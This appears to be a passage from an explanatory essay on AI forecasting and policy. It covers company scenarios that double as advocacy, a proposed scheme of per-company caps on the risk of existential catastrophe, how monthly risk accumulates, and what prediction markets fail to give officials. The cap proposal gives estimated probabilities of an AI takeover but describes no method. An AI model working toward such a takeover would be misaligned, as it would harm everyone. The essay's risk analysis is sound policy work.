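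Some organisations write scenarios openly to influence policy. Anthropic published two about competition between the United States and China in 2028. In one, policymakers tighten controls on chips, make it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies, which gain a commanding lead. In the other, policymakers don't take these steps, and China nearly catches up. The scenarios are best read as an argument for the recommended policies, made by a company that stands to gain from a larger American lead.

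A government could also build forecasts into its rules. Lifland and his colleagues proposed that outside assessors estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe at each AI company, and that the government require every company to keep its risk below a limit. In their example, companies moving at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. The rules might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The team calculated that, with three leading companies, this would mean an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

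Such a limit would need regular revision because the risk accumulates. If each of three companies runs an independent 1% risk every month, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years, so a slower transition would need a lower monthly limit to keep the total the same. The team also expected companies to press the assessors for low estimates. Many years without a catastrophe would not show whether an assessor was biased, because they could result from either low risk or good luck.

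### What decision-makers still lack

Forecasting researchers acknowledge that their work has often not met decision-makers' needs. They say that forecasts of a policy's effects are often the most useful, but that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. Market participants also have little reason to explain their estimates or to forecast events many years away. All these problems affect questions about a long pause.

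Governments also have to decide whose forecasts to trust. They usually rely on established experts, many of whom do not use forecasting websites, and officials cannot easily cite a market price in a report. But both experts and people with excellent forecasting records have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Researchers are still trying to identify which forecasters are reliable on AI.

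Kokotajlo's group has a different problem, because it recommends policies it does not expect governments to adopt. He told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. This is reasonable as advocacy, but an official with a week to choose between three modest options may get little help from a plan that its own authors give a 5–20% chance.

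Forecasting researchers expect AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, so an official could ask about the exact wording of a draft order and supply confidential documents as background. But unless the official asked what the order would cause, the forecast could still reflect the conditions that made a pause likely as well as the effects of the pause itself.
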